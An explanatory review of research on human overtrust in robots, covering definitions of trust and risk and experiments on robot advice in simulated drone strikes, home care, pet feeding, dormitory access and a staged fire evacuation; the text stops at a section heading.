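# Overtrust in robots: evidence from decision support, emergencies and security

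## What overtrust in a robot means and how the three contexts differ

Overtrust in a robot means accepting a risk because one underestimates how likely the robot is to fail or deceive, or how bad the result would be. A nurse who gives up a correct recollection because a care robot has a different record, an office worker who follows a robot past a marked exit during a fire, and a student who holds a locked door open for a delivery robot that should not be let in may all be overtrusting the robot. Each may also have judged the risk correctly, and telling the two cases apart is most of the difficulty of the subject.

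Researchers have looked for overtrust mainly in three contexts. In decision support, a robot advises a person on a judgement, such as whom to target in a simulated drone strike. In an emergency, a robot directs or leads people towards an exit; the best-known experiment filled a corridor with artificial smoke. In security, a robot asks for access or information, as one did at the door of a university dormitory, or stands guard. Most of the classic experiments date from 2011 to 2018. Their robots followed a script or a hidden person steered them, so the results are evidence of how people respond to a machine that seems autonomous, but reveal little about what robots of the time could do unaided.

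Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace concern about overtrust to the computerised decision aids of the early 1980s, whose users tended to take the advice even when it was plainly wrong. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley supplied two terms that the field still uses. Misuse is inappropriate reliance on automation, and disuse is the rejection of automation that would have helped. Overtrust can lead to misuse, but general suspicion of machines is not the solution, because it can lead to disuse. Operators in paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

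### Trust, reliance and compliance

The standard definition of trust in a machine comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004). They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, a 2026 paper, still starts from this definition.

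In *Recognizing Situations that Demand Trust*, the roboticists Wagner and Arkin (2011) reworked that definition so that a robot could compute with it. They define trust as the belief of a trustor (the one who trusts) that a trustee (the one trusted) will act to mitigate the trustor's risk, in a situation where the trustor has put its own outcomes at risk. They preferred "belief" to "attitude" because one can express a belief as a probability. Later in the paper, they mistakenly write that the *trustee* puts its outcomes at risk. Several later papers copied the mistake, including *Piggybacking Robots*, the dormitory study by Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017). Only the original wording makes sense, because the trustor is the one who can get hurt, as when one person falls backwards into another's arms.

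*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) still reports a lack of consensus on a definition, and Mehrotra and colleagues note that researchers often confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance. That confusion harms the evidence more than differences in wording do, because trust is a state of mind and reliance is something a person does. Lee and See place the two on a chain: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated controller and mean to use it, yet have no time to switch it on. Conversely, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists reasons for relying on a system that have little to do with trusting it, such as saving time, reducing workload or finding out what the system can do.

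Reliance means letting a robot's output or action replace one's own judgement or effort. Compliance means doing what a robot says or asks, for any reason. A guard who leaves the night round to a patrol robot and never checks its work relies on the robot but isn't following a request from it. People can also comply without relying on the robot, for example by holding a door for it because refusing feels rude.

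The way researchers measure trust tends to blur these distinctions again. Booth and colleagues, who used both methods, report that some researchers ask participants how much they trust a robot, while others infer trust from compliance. *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2013) adopts a definition of trust as a belief but measures it as the probability that a person will follow a robot to an exit. This probability measures compliance, and it also measures trust only if nothing else makes people follow the robot.

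### What makes trust too much

Lee and See define calibration as the match between how far a person trusts a system and what the system can do. Overtrust is poor calibration in which trust exceeds the system's capability, while in distrust it falls short. They also describe trust by its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in a robot's performance barely changes the user's trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or to the machine as a whole. A person whose trust has low specificity will trust a robot in a fire because it can find its way round an office, though it may not be able to handle a fire. Calibration is still a goal in recent work. In *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) ask designers to promote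 trust that aligns with a robot's skills.

Defining overtrust in terms of risk has become common in robotics. *Overtrusting robots*, a 2021 research agenda by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, says that a person overtrusts a robot when they misunderstand the risk of an action because they underestimate the loss that a breach of trust would bring, the chance that the robot will make such a mistake, or both. This definition considers the possible loss as well as the robot's capability, and that loss depends on the situation and on who is in it. A parent might know exactly how often a powered exoskeleton stumbles and still misjudge what a fall would do to a small child. This example is plausible, because *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes a survey in which most parents expected their children, whose average age was under nine, to use such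 a device for risky activities like running, jumping or climbing.

Aroyo and colleagues wrote their agenda after an online workshop in September 2020, where 25 people from robotics, law, philosophy and other disciplines tried to define overtrust. The group found it hard to state necessary and sufficient conditions. One participant thought the idea strange because it puts trust on a scale that extends past the optimum. But the group agreed that overtrust requires reliance on the robot and an expectation that it can perform beyond its actual limits. Aroyo and colleagues also distinguish overtrust, in which a user actively credits the system with more than it can do, from complacency, in which the user has stopped paying attention. They further distinguish epistemic trust, in the quality of a robot's information, from pragmatic trust, in its physical abilities. An adviser robot requires epistemic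 trust, while a guidance robot requires both because it must locate the exit and be able to get there.

A robot trying to enter a building is not there to further the goals of the person with the key, so Lee and See's definition fits the case poorly. Booth and colleagues instead define overtrust as the belief that the robot will not act with deception and will not put the trustor at risk. Taken literally, this would include a correct belief about an honest robot, but their abstract calls the belief "unfounded", which excludes that case. Their definition adds deception, which the risk definition can cover if the chance of failure includes the chance that the robot, or whoever controls it, is not doing what it appears to do. A robot can mislead without having intentions of its own. Aroyo and colleagues argue that designers may deliberately make a robot appear empathetic, or may neglect people's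 readiness to see human traits in machines (anthropomorphism).

Automation bias, a related idea, is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over conflicting information. An evacuee who follows a robot's directions against the exit sign makes what psychologists call an error of commission. A guard who misses an intruder because the patrol robot raised no alarm makes an error of omission. An observer can establish the bias without knowing its cause. Some people may believe that the machine is more reliable, while others may be avoiding the work of checking. Unlike overtrust, automation bias doesn't require a risk, so someone who accepts a computer's count of dots over their own with nothing at stake shows only automation bias.

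### The risk account

Wagner, Robinette and Howard give the fullest formal account of trust as a decision about risk. They use game theory's outcome tables but drop its assumption that players know the game in advance and act from rational self-interest. Their running example is the trust fall, in which one person leans back and another is supposed to catch them. Wagner and Arkin value leaning back at 6 if the partner catches the person and −6 if not, and staying upright at 0 whatever the partner does.

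Write K for the trustor's outcome when the trustee keeps trust, V for the outcome when the trustee violates it, and N for the outcome of not trusting. A situation demands trust when the trustor must act without knowing what the trustee will do, and when

1. K − V is greater than some threshold ε₁, so that the trustee's choice makes a real difference to a trustor who trusts;
2. N changes by less than a small amount ε₂ with the trustee's choice, so that there is a way to avoid depending on the trustee;
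3. K > N > V, so that kept trust beats no trust, and no trust beats violated trust.

The trustor must also believe, with a probability above some level k, that the trustee will honour that trust. Wagner and colleagues tested the conditions on 128 people, who read short stories about investing, navigating and hiring. In 93% of 640 responses to stories that met the conditions, readers agreed that the choice indicated trust. Agreement was lower for stories that broke at least one condition, with readers accepting in only 66% of 896 responses that the choice did not indicate trust. Readers seem to recognise trust when the conditions are met, but also often see it when they are not.

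Risk is the size of a loss times its probability, summed over the possible losses: R = Σ L × p. In the trust fall, the loss is 6 − (−6) = 12, so a one-in-ten chance of hitting the floor gives R = 1.2. The trustor compares R with a personal threshold, θ, which represents their aversion to that kind of risk at that moment. All these quantities are the trustor's own estimates, and the true risk plays no part in the decision. A person overtrusts when they estimate L or p to be lower than it really is.

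Robinette and colleagues proposed idealised losses for a building on fire: 5 for searching for an exit without the robot, 0 for following a robot that guides safely, and 20 for following one that does not. Following therefore has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of bad guidance is below 5/20, or 25%. They also drew up a table for an "overly trusting" evacuee, who sees no risk in following and so would follow a robot whatever its failure rate.

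The loss from ignoring the robot is fixed in these values. Real alternatives can fail too, since a familiar stairwell may be full of smoke, so the comparison must include a probability of failure for each option. Suppose a known exit fails 2% of the time. An evacuee believes the robot's route fails 1% of the time, but it actually fails 20% of the time. A failure on either route means a loss of 100 units.

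- The known exit has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2.
- The robot's route, as the evacuee sees it, has an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1.
- The robot's route in fact has an expected loss of 0.20 × 100 = 20.

The evacuee follows the robot to save one unit and takes on eighteen more than the known exit would have cost. That is overtrust.

If the robot's true failure rate is instead 1%, the evacuee may still turn away from the exit and follow the robot for the same reason, but that reason is now sound, so there is no overtrust. A camera in the corridor would record the same scene in both cases. The outcome doesn't show whether someone overtrusted the robot either. At a true failure rate of 20%, four in five overtrusting evacuees get out unharmed, and at 1%, one in a hundred is harmed despite making a good decision.

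An evacuee can also misjudge the size of the loss. One who knows that the robot's route fails 4% of the time, but believes that a failure means only a detour with a loss of 25 units, again arrives at an expected loss of 1. The true expected loss is 4, twice that of the known exit. Other mistakes don't change which route is better. If the robot's route fails 1.5% of the time, an evacuee who believes it fails 1% of the time is slightly miscalibrated and, on Lee and See's definition, overtrusts the robot. But the true expected loss of 1.5 is still lower than the known exit's, so it would be odd to say that the evacuee accepted the risk *because* of the error.

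*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) reports an experiment on home care in which a family healthcare robot contradicted human memory. Participants were more likely to side with the robot, and most often assumed that the human had misremembered or overlooked something. Whether the robot communicated with low or high transparency made no difference. The paper interprets these results as a sign of overtrust, but that conclusion also depends on how often the robot and human memory are wrong. If the robot errs less often, siding with it is sensible.

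### Other reasons for following a robot

People who follow an untrustworthy robot do not necessarily trust it. Wagner and colleagues point out that people often fail to notice that they have an alternative. An onlooker then sees a decision to trust, although the person saw only one option. Social pressure can have the same effect, as when someone in a trust fall sees the risk clearly but leans back to avoid losing face. Wagner and Arkin use the term "forced trust" for situations in which every available action leaves the trustor vulnerable to what the trustee does.

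*Modeling Human-Robot Trust in Emergencies*, a short 2014 paper by Robinette, Wagner and Howard, divides the risk that a person perceives in an emergency into situational risk, which comes from the surroundings (alarms, smoke, gunshots), and agent risk, which comes from the robot's looks and behaviour. Situational risk generally makes people more likely to follow the robot, while agent risk makes them less likely to. More smoke can therefore lead more people to follow the robot without improving anyone's opinion of it.

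Refusal is just as ambiguous. Robinette and colleagues describe an evacuee who believes that the robot knows the way out but ignores it because the rest of the family is somewhere in the building, and leaving them behind would be worse than any failure of the robot.

To establish overtrust, a researcher would want to know what chance of failure and what loss the person had in mind, whether the person saw another option, and how the person's estimates compare with the truth. Comparing them with the truth is awkward in most experiments, because the robot's errors are scripted and participants have no access to the script. The fairer standard is the estimate participants could have reached from what they had seen of the robot and been told about it.

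### How the contexts differ

Decision support, emergencies and security put different values into the comparison of risks, and they leave different traces for a researcher to measure.

| | Decision support | Emergency guidance | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | Often a third party, such as a patient or the people in a target area; sometimes the user | The evacuee, and anyone who comes along | Mostly other residents or the organisation; the person at the door only in part |
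| Own judgement to set against the robot's | Usually yes, and often on record before the robot gives its view | In part: memory of the way in, exit signs, if the person notices them | Little: a rule about strangers and a guess at the robot's purpose |
| Time available | From seconds to days, depending on the task | Seconds or minutes | A few seconds at a door; longer in conversation or on guard duty |
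| Feedback | Often late or absent | Quick, but perhaps too late to act on | Often none, because a successful deception goes unnoticed |
| Could the robot be hostile? | Seldom the main worry; the usual fear is error | Seldom, though an evacuee may suspect it | Yes, and this is the central worry |
| What the error looks like | A correct judgement reversed | A wrong route | A breach: an open door, a lost secret, an intruder missed |

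Security fits the definitions least well, because Wagner and Arkin describe a trustor who risks its own outcomes, while someone who lets a robot into a dormitory mostly puts other people at risk. Booth and colleagues note that a robot inside could film the residents, steal from them or carry a bomb, and each of the two buildings in their study housed 350 to 500 people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the robot steals from one of 400 residents at random, causing a loss of 100 units. The expected loss is 1 unit for the building but 0.0025 for the person holding the door. That person may have estimated both figures correctly and let the robot in because refusing felt worse than a loss of 0.0025. This is carelessness with other people's safety, and better information about robots would not fix it. Booth and colleagues nonetheless count every successful entry as overtrust, even when the people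 who let the robot in had identified it as a possible bomb threat and so can hardly have believed that it carried no risk.

A robot's good record is also weaker evidence of safety when there may be an adversary. If a guidance robot has led a hundred drills without a mistake, that is some evidence that it will lead the next one correctly. A hundred harmless visits by a delivery robot are much weaker evidence about the next visit, because an attacker can wait for the visit that matters or take over a robot that people have learned to trust. Booth and colleagues cite demonstrations of such takeovers on household and surgical robots.

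In emergencies the person's own life is at stake, so the definitions fit well. Wagner and colleagues contrast the evacuee with the operator of a robot, whom earlier research on trust mostly studied. An operator can watch the robot and take back control when it errs, but an evacuee cannot steer it and has to choose between its directions and their own intuition in a place that may be filling with smoke. Deliberate deception by the robot is a minor theme. Robinette and colleagues assume that the robot never gives bad guidance on purpose, though one participant in their earlier simulation felt that the robot was trying to lead him away from the exit.

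Decision support allows the cleanest measurement of overtrust. The experimenter can ask people for an answer before and after the robot gives its own, and count decision reversals, in which people switch from their first answer to the robot's. An experimenter who also knows the right answer can distinguish people the robot corrected from people it misled, but cannot tell from the count why they changed their minds.

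## Laboratory experiments on following a robot's advice

The most detailed experiment on decision reversals is reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Volunteers controlled a simulated armed drone with advice from a robot, not knowing that the advice was random. When the robot disagreed with them, they usually switched to its answer. The experiment clearly shows that the robot swayed people, but it is harder to say whether they trusted it too much, because they had little chance to discover how bad its advice was.

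### The simulated drone strikes

The drone visited 12 destinations. At each one, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot then gave its own answer, and the participant answered again and rated their confidence again. After one more comment from the robot, the participant either launched a missile or withdrew.

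The robot disagreed with the participant's first answer on half of the trials, regardless of whether that answer was correct, and participants got no feedback on their accuracy during the task. In its introduction the robot said that it was programmed to process images of this kind, that it could be wrong and that the final decision was the participant's. In a practice round it agreed with every answer the participant gave. The researchers also showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike leaves. They told participants that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so participants could not prevent civilian deaths by never firing.

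Holbrook and colleagues ran the task first with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and then with 423 adults online.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Missile decisions that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
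| Mean confidence in the first answer | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| Change in confidence, answer kept after agreement | +16.0 | +16.1 |
| Change in confidence, answer kept despite disagreement | −9.5 | −8.4 |
| Change in confidence, answer reversed after disagreement | −0.5 | +4.0 |

People almost never changed an answer that the robot had agreed with, so they reversed their answers because the robot disagreed, not because they were asked twice. The percentages are shares of decisions, but the university's press release, *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (UC Merced, 2024), reports them as "about two-thirds of people". Each participant faced six disagreements and could give way on only some of them.

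When the robot disagreed, people were more likely to keep answers they had been confident in. In the laboratory, mean initial confidence was 66 for the answers people kept and 49 for those they changed. The online figures were almost the same. People were also less likely to change their answer when they had first seen an ally than when they had first seen an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation, and suggest that bad advice to attack may sway people less than bad advice to hold back.

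### What the advice cost in accuracy

The damage done by random advice depends on which answers people give up. Suppose that the laboratory participants had no sense of which of their answers were wrong, and reversed 58.3% of right and wrong answers alike. Taking 72.1% of first answers as correct, the result after a disagreement would be:

- right answers kept: 0.721 × 0.417 = 0.301
- wrong answers corrected: 0.279 × 0.583 = 0.163
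- total correct: 0.463, or about 46%

The reported figure is 53.8%, so participants did better than that, probably because they reversed wrong answers more often than right ones. Reversal rates of 53% for right answers and 72% for wrong ones would produce both the 58.3% and the 53.8%. These rates fit the paper's statistical model, in which a wrong first answer roughly doubled the odds of a reversal, so people evidently had some sense of when they had made a mistake.

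The online figures do not fit together so well. If participants had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, their final accuracy when the robot disagreed would have been 0.650 × 0.327 + 0.350 × 0.673 = 0.448, or about 45%. Holbrook and colleagues again found that people reversed wrong answers more often, which should have raised accuracy above 45%, to roughly 50% if the model's estimate is right, but they report 41.3%. To produce that figure, participants would have had to reverse 70% of their right answers and only 62% of their wrong ones, the opposite of the pattern in the model. Alternatively, their first answers would have had to be right more than 75% of the time when the robot disagreed, compared with 65% overall, which is unlikely to have happened by chance over some 2,500 disagreements. The article does not explain the discrepancy. The laboratory loss of 18.3 percentage points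 is therefore more reliable, and the online loss of 23.7 points may actually be closer to 15.

Both losses apply only to trials on which the robot disagreed with the participant. When it agreed, people kept their answers and their accuracy hardly changed. Over all 12 trials, the laboratory participants' accuracy fell from 72% to about 63%.

### Whether the reversals were overtrust

Participants overtrusted the robot, given its true reliability. Its advice was random between two options, so it was right half of the time. It was right less often when it disagreed with a participant, because it could then be right only if the participant was wrong, and participants were wrong in about 28% of the laboratory cases. In terms of the risk framework, participants underestimated the chance that the robot would fail.

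They could not see the robot's true reliability, however. Let *p* be the chance that the person is right about an image and *q* the chance that the robot is, and suppose that their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the robot is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)].

This is more than one half whenever *q* is greater than *p*, so anyone who believes the robot is the better judge of an image should switch. A person who puts their own chance of being right at 55% and the robot's at 75% should expect the robot to be right in 71% of disagreements. The high stakes don't change this, because mistakes in either direction lead to deaths and the more probable answer is still the better choice.

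Participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. Their confidence was 55 on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely", which suggests they would have welcomed a second opinion, though it doesn't mean they had a 55% chance of being right.

Participants had little evidence against that belief. Holbrook and colleagues point out that they might have inferred that the robot was faulty, because it had admitted it was fallible and then disagreed with them half of the time. The admission is weak evidence, because a system that is right 95% of the time is also fallible. The disagreements are only slightly stronger evidence. Someone who is guessing will disagree with any partner half of the time, however good the partner is. Even a participant who somehow knew that their own accuracy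 was 72% would expect a robot with 90% accuracy to disagree on about four trials out of 12. Six disagreements would favour a random robot over that accurate one by only about two to one.

Participants therefore trusted the robot more than its abilities warranted, but the experiment does not show overtrust by the fairer standard of what they could have known. It does show that a short introduction from a robot and one round of agreement can be enough for people to treat it as an authority, even when it cannot process images at all.

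Neither experiment compared the robot with a human adviser. People might have deferred just as often to a stranger who claimed experience with aerial photographs. Nguyen (2025), in *When Robots Err*, a dissertation from Darmstadt, did compare robots with people, but as sources of news. In one online and one laboratory experiment, participants accepted news from robots more readily than news from humans and were worse at telling the false items from the true. The second result is more worrying because being worse at telling true from false doesn't help with any source, whereas believing more readily could help when the source is usually right.

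### Competence or conformity

People may change their answers because they believe the robot, or because they find it uncomfortable to contradict it. Holbrook and colleagues argue that the main reason is belief in the robot's competence. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often when it disagreed, and gained more confidence when it agreed. The online experiment also asked about skill at this particular task, and participants gave way more often when they thought the robot was more capable relative to themselves.

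The argument is weakened because participants gave these ratings after the 12 trials. By then, someone who had deferred to the robot several times had a reason to think it clever, so the ratings may partly be a result of the reversals. They also correlated positively with ratings of the robot's likeability and lifelikeness, so "intelligent" may partly express general goodwill. In the laboratory, at least, participants filled in the questionnaire out of the robot's sight, which should have reduced any wish to be polite to it.

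In the laboratory, the confidence of participants who switched to the robot's answer stayed at about 49, and online it rose by only four points. This also fits poorly with the competence account, since people who adopt a better judge's answer should feel surer than before. They may have thought the robot only slightly better than themselves, which would still justify switching, or some of them may have given way without being convinced.

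The online experiment offers better evidence against social pressure. Two of its three robots thanked participants who changed their minds and repeated their objections to those who did not. The third showed its verdict in a text box and did not comment on what participants decided. People still reversed 65.1% of their answers when the text box contradicted them, compared with 67.9% and 68.9% for the other two robots, so spoken pressure can explain only a few percentage points of the effect. Deference to authority is harder to rule out, because the researchers had presented all three robots as partners in the task. Holbrook and colleagues do not exclude it, concluding that people acted on trust in the robot's competence "rather than (or in addition to)" other motives.

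Asking people what they think went wrong gets closer to their reasons. *Who Should I Believe?*, the home-care experiment, did this with 176 people online. They watched a video in which a robot tells its user to take medication at 4 pm, while the user remembers 5 pm. Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 113, or 68.1%, went with the robot. Participants also named the most likely cause of the conflict, and their choices partly followed from it:

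| Most likely cause, according to the participant | Number of people | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user misremembered or made a mistake | 63 | 87.3% |
| The clocks had changed | 16 | 62.5% |
| The robot had malfunctioned or had wrong information | 35 | 45.7% |
| Someone else had altered the robot's information | 35 | 34.3% |

For people in the first row, following the robot was consistent with their explanation. The last two rows are more troubling, because the 28 people in them thought the robot's record had most likely gone wrong or been altered, yet took the medication at the time it gave. They were a quarter of everyone who followed the robot. Some may have reasoned that a partner had changed the schedule correctly, or that an hour would do no harm, but belief in the robot's competence does not obviously explain why this group followed it. The participants were also judging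 a fictional user's memory, which they may have doubted more easily than they would doubt their own.

A robot that explained where its information came from changed what people thought had gone wrong more than it changed their decisions. The share of people who blamed the user fell from 50% to 22%, and the share who suspected that somebody had altered the record rose from 5% to 35%. Among those who chose one of the two times, 63% followed the robot that explained itself and 73% followed the one that did not. This ten-point difference was not statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a real effect that large.

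Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, studied first encounters, in which a person has no history with the robot and only moments to decide. Earlier researchers had often asked people whether they complied because they trusted the robot, which is a leading question. Weerawardhana and colleagues asked only why people complied. In their three situations, a robot asks people to follow it during a fire alarm, asks them for an identity document, or asks them to unplug the internet cable of another robot that it says has malfunctioned.

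In one of the three pilot studies, which surveyed 50 people online, 94% said they would follow the robot in the fire, 32% that they would pull out the cable and 26% that they would hand over their document. The figures rose to 96%, 44% and 38% when people were told that a specialist, such as a fire marshal or a security guard, had deployed the robot. In the fire, people would often follow the robot for reasons other than trust, explaining that they would not know where else to go. In another pilot, some participants made up an official purpose for the robot, and one was ready to listen to it because it reminded them of the clever little robots in *Star Wars*.

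Weerawardhana and colleagues conclude that the request for a document is the best of the three tests of trust, because people feel that it involves both a risk and a choice. They measured intentions, which were not stable. In the pilot, where 46 people at a university watched videos of the robots, 66% to 88% were willing to unplug the cable, compared with 32% online.

### Physical presence and humanlike form

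It may matter whether advice comes from a robot or from just a voice or a line of text. In *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) examine the hypothesis that a physical body measurably affects how people perceive social interactions and how well these go. They note that the benefit is less obvious when a robot doesn't need to touch anything. Giving advice is one such case.

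Earlier experiments nonetheless found an advantage for robots that were physically present. In the best known, *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2011), a robot asked people to do odd things, such as throw books into the trash, and they complied more often when it was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* reports an advantage of presence for advice on puzzles. Its 100 participants received no advice, random advice from a robot, or personalised advice from a voice, a robot on video or a robot in the room.

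Holbrook and colleagues therefore expected more reversals with a robot in the room. In their laboratory experiment, 66 participants did the task with a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall, and the other 69 saw an animated version projected at the same height. People rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent, at 4.09 against 3.86 out of 5, but its presence had no detectable effect on identifications, missile decisions or confidence. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that both versions were so humanlike that physical presence made little further difference.

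The kind of request may also matter. A person who throws away a book because a robot asks is doing a favour or obeying an order, rather than acting on a belief that the robot is probably right, and refusing is more awkward when the robot is physically present. A disputed photograph is a question of fact, and the robot's presence is no evidence of how well it sees. On this reading, the two results are compatible, and the book experiment is evidence about compliance more than about trust.

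Humanlike form made little difference either. Online, Holbrook and colleagues compared the animated humanoid with two versions of a box-like machine with cameras, one that spoke the same lines and one that used the text box. The talking machine swayed people at least as much as the humanoid did, and both swayed them slightly more than the text box. The small advantage therefore came from conversation, not from a face and limbs. People did not find the humanoid more intelligent than the other two, and they rated the talking machine about as humanlike as the humanoid.

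Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people look for a fit between the robot and the job. Recognising images seems like work for a machine, so a face adds nothing, but it might help a robot that advises on other people's intentions. The results from the videos used by Weerawardhana and colleagues are consistent with this. In the fire scenario, 93% said they would follow a robot with a partly human shape, against 79% for a small box on wheels. But the box did better when it asked for a document (38% against 25%) or for the cable to be unplugged (88% against 66%). People described the larger robot as professional and authoritative and the smaller one as cute and unthreatening, so an appearance that helps a robot to lead people may make them less likely to agree to its requests.

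### How a good record builds trust

Unlike the drone experiments, *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) gave participants a record by which to judge their adviser, and it was almost perfect. The 110 participants imagined a 28-day safari holiday while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between a trip to the jungle, with attractive videos and interesting facts, and a tedious car journey to a village, where they could check whether the robot had fed the cat and call relatives for help if it had not. The cat could survive for two and a half days without food. The robot worked until the fourth week and then failed on three days in a row. The 64 participants (58.2%) who spent all three days in the jungle lost the cat.

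| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 (robot fails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (0–10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Checks per week | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Trust grew mostly in the first week, and this growth outweighed what people had learned beforehand. The half of the participants who had seen a video of the robot getting a meal wrong began with a trust of 3.5, against 6.5 for those who had seen it succeed. After a week of successful feeding, the scores were 6.8 and 7.6. Bad customer reviews had a weaker and briefer effect than the video. Neither the video nor the reviews significantly changed how often people checked. The cat died for 52% of those who had seen the failure and 64% of those who had seen the success, a difference that could be due to chance in a group of this size.

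Ullrich and colleagues count every use of a system beyond its actual capability or reliability as overtrust, whatever the motive. They anticipate the objection that this is unfair because anybody would trust a machine after three good weeks. A good record does justify more trust, but not leaving the robot unchecked for three days, because a feeder that has jammed will probably stay jammed. Checking every other day, or 3.5 times a week, would have caught any failure in time. Participants came close to that rate in the first week and then checked less often, which looks like a real lapse of vigilance.

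It is unclear how much of the lapse was due to misjudged risk. Because the cat was not real, a person could foresee the danger to it and still prefer to watch the jungle videos, which were real. However, participants said they had behaved much as they would in reality, and pet owners lost the cat almost as often as other people (51% against 63%).

A bad record affects behaviour less than a good one. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, introduced people to a home companion robot that either worked correctly or made mistakes, and then had it make unusual requests. Kannan, Yu and colleagues, whose *Faulty Robot HRI Study* builds on this experiment, describe the requests as carrying different levels of risk. People considered the faulty robot less reliable and trustworthy, but its faults did not substantially affect whether they did what it asked. The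 kind of request mattered more, including whether its effects could be undone. This suggests that people were considering the consequences of each request as well as the robot itself.

People's stated trust and their behaviour also differ when the advice comes from AI systems that have no body. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to errors by the AI. In that study, people's reliance on the system fell after the errors, but by less than their stated trust. A questionnaire given after a failure may therefore make people look more cautious than they are.

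### The biases proposed as causes

Nguyen attributes compliance with faulty robots to automation bias, and proposes that people tacitly compare their own ability with the robot's, judge the robot more capable and defer to it. The evidence comes from a laboratory experiment held in a company and an online experiment. In the online experiment, the bias made people's decisions worse. The effect was stronger in emotional tasks and weaker when the robot was highly reliable.

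The ability ratings in the drone experiment fit this mechanism closely. But comparing abilities is a bias only if people tend to get the comparison wrong, and experiments with a faulty robot ensure that they do. To show a general bias, researchers would need to vary the robot's quality from poor to excellent and find that people overrate it at every level or don't notice the difference.

Nguyen also draws on diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a decision when others share in it. Ullrich and colleagues similarly suggest that in emergencies people may see a robot as someone to share the blame with. This would explain why a person might follow a robot they do not believe. However, it fits poorly with the drone task, in which the robot told people that the decision was theirs and they still followed its advice.

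Ullrich and colleagues propose several further reasons why trust grows over time. People look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and they easily take a day without trouble as confirmation. They also infer from one success that the robot is good at many things. And they may adjust their beliefs to suit their wishes. Someone who wants to see the jungle can ease the conflict by deciding that the robot is perfectly reliable. Psychologists call this reducing dissonance, and it could also explain why people who had obeyed the drone robot then rated it as intelligent. The feeding experiment found that trust rose and checking declined, as all these explanations would predict, but it did not test them separately.

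A simpler explanation is that people follow a machine's advice to save effort, but this may not be the only reason. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its kind of error after the assistance stopped, and extended the error to ambiguous cases. They seem to have learned the error from the AI, since someone who was only saving effort would have had no particular reason to keep making it.

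### Moral advice and robots that can argue

People are warier of a robot's advice when it concerns right and wrong. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decisions, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants advised by the robot often questioned whether a computer program could understand morality, and some were willing to use it for information but not for guidance. None described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. This is consistent with people deferring to a machine where they think it has the relevant skill. However, written reasons cannot show how much the advice influenced someone. Participants in the drone task might also have explained their reversals by saying that, on reflection, the image did look like an enemy.

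The robots in the drone and home-care experiments followed scripts. The drone robots chose at random among prepared phrases with the same meaning, and the home-care robot played its part in a recorded scene. Unlike a robot that speaks through a language model, neither could make up a reason for its answer or respond to an unexpected objection. A robot that can argue could increase deference by making bad advice sound considered, or reduce it by giving people reasons they can check. Two of the six studies that Fike and colleagues reviewed concerned ChatGPT without a robot, but neither measured whether people kept relying on it after it made a mistake.

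## A staged fire with a robot that had already failed

In the drone and home-care experiments, bad advice could not hurt the person who took it. Robinette, Li and colleagues wanted participants to feel that they were in danger. For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), they filled a hallway with artificial smoke and watched whether people left by the door they knew or went where a robot pointed. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it lose its way minutes before. The experiment clearly shows that people will follow a machine that has just failed, but it is much less clear why, and some of the possible reasons are not overtrust.

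### The walk, the smoke and the choice

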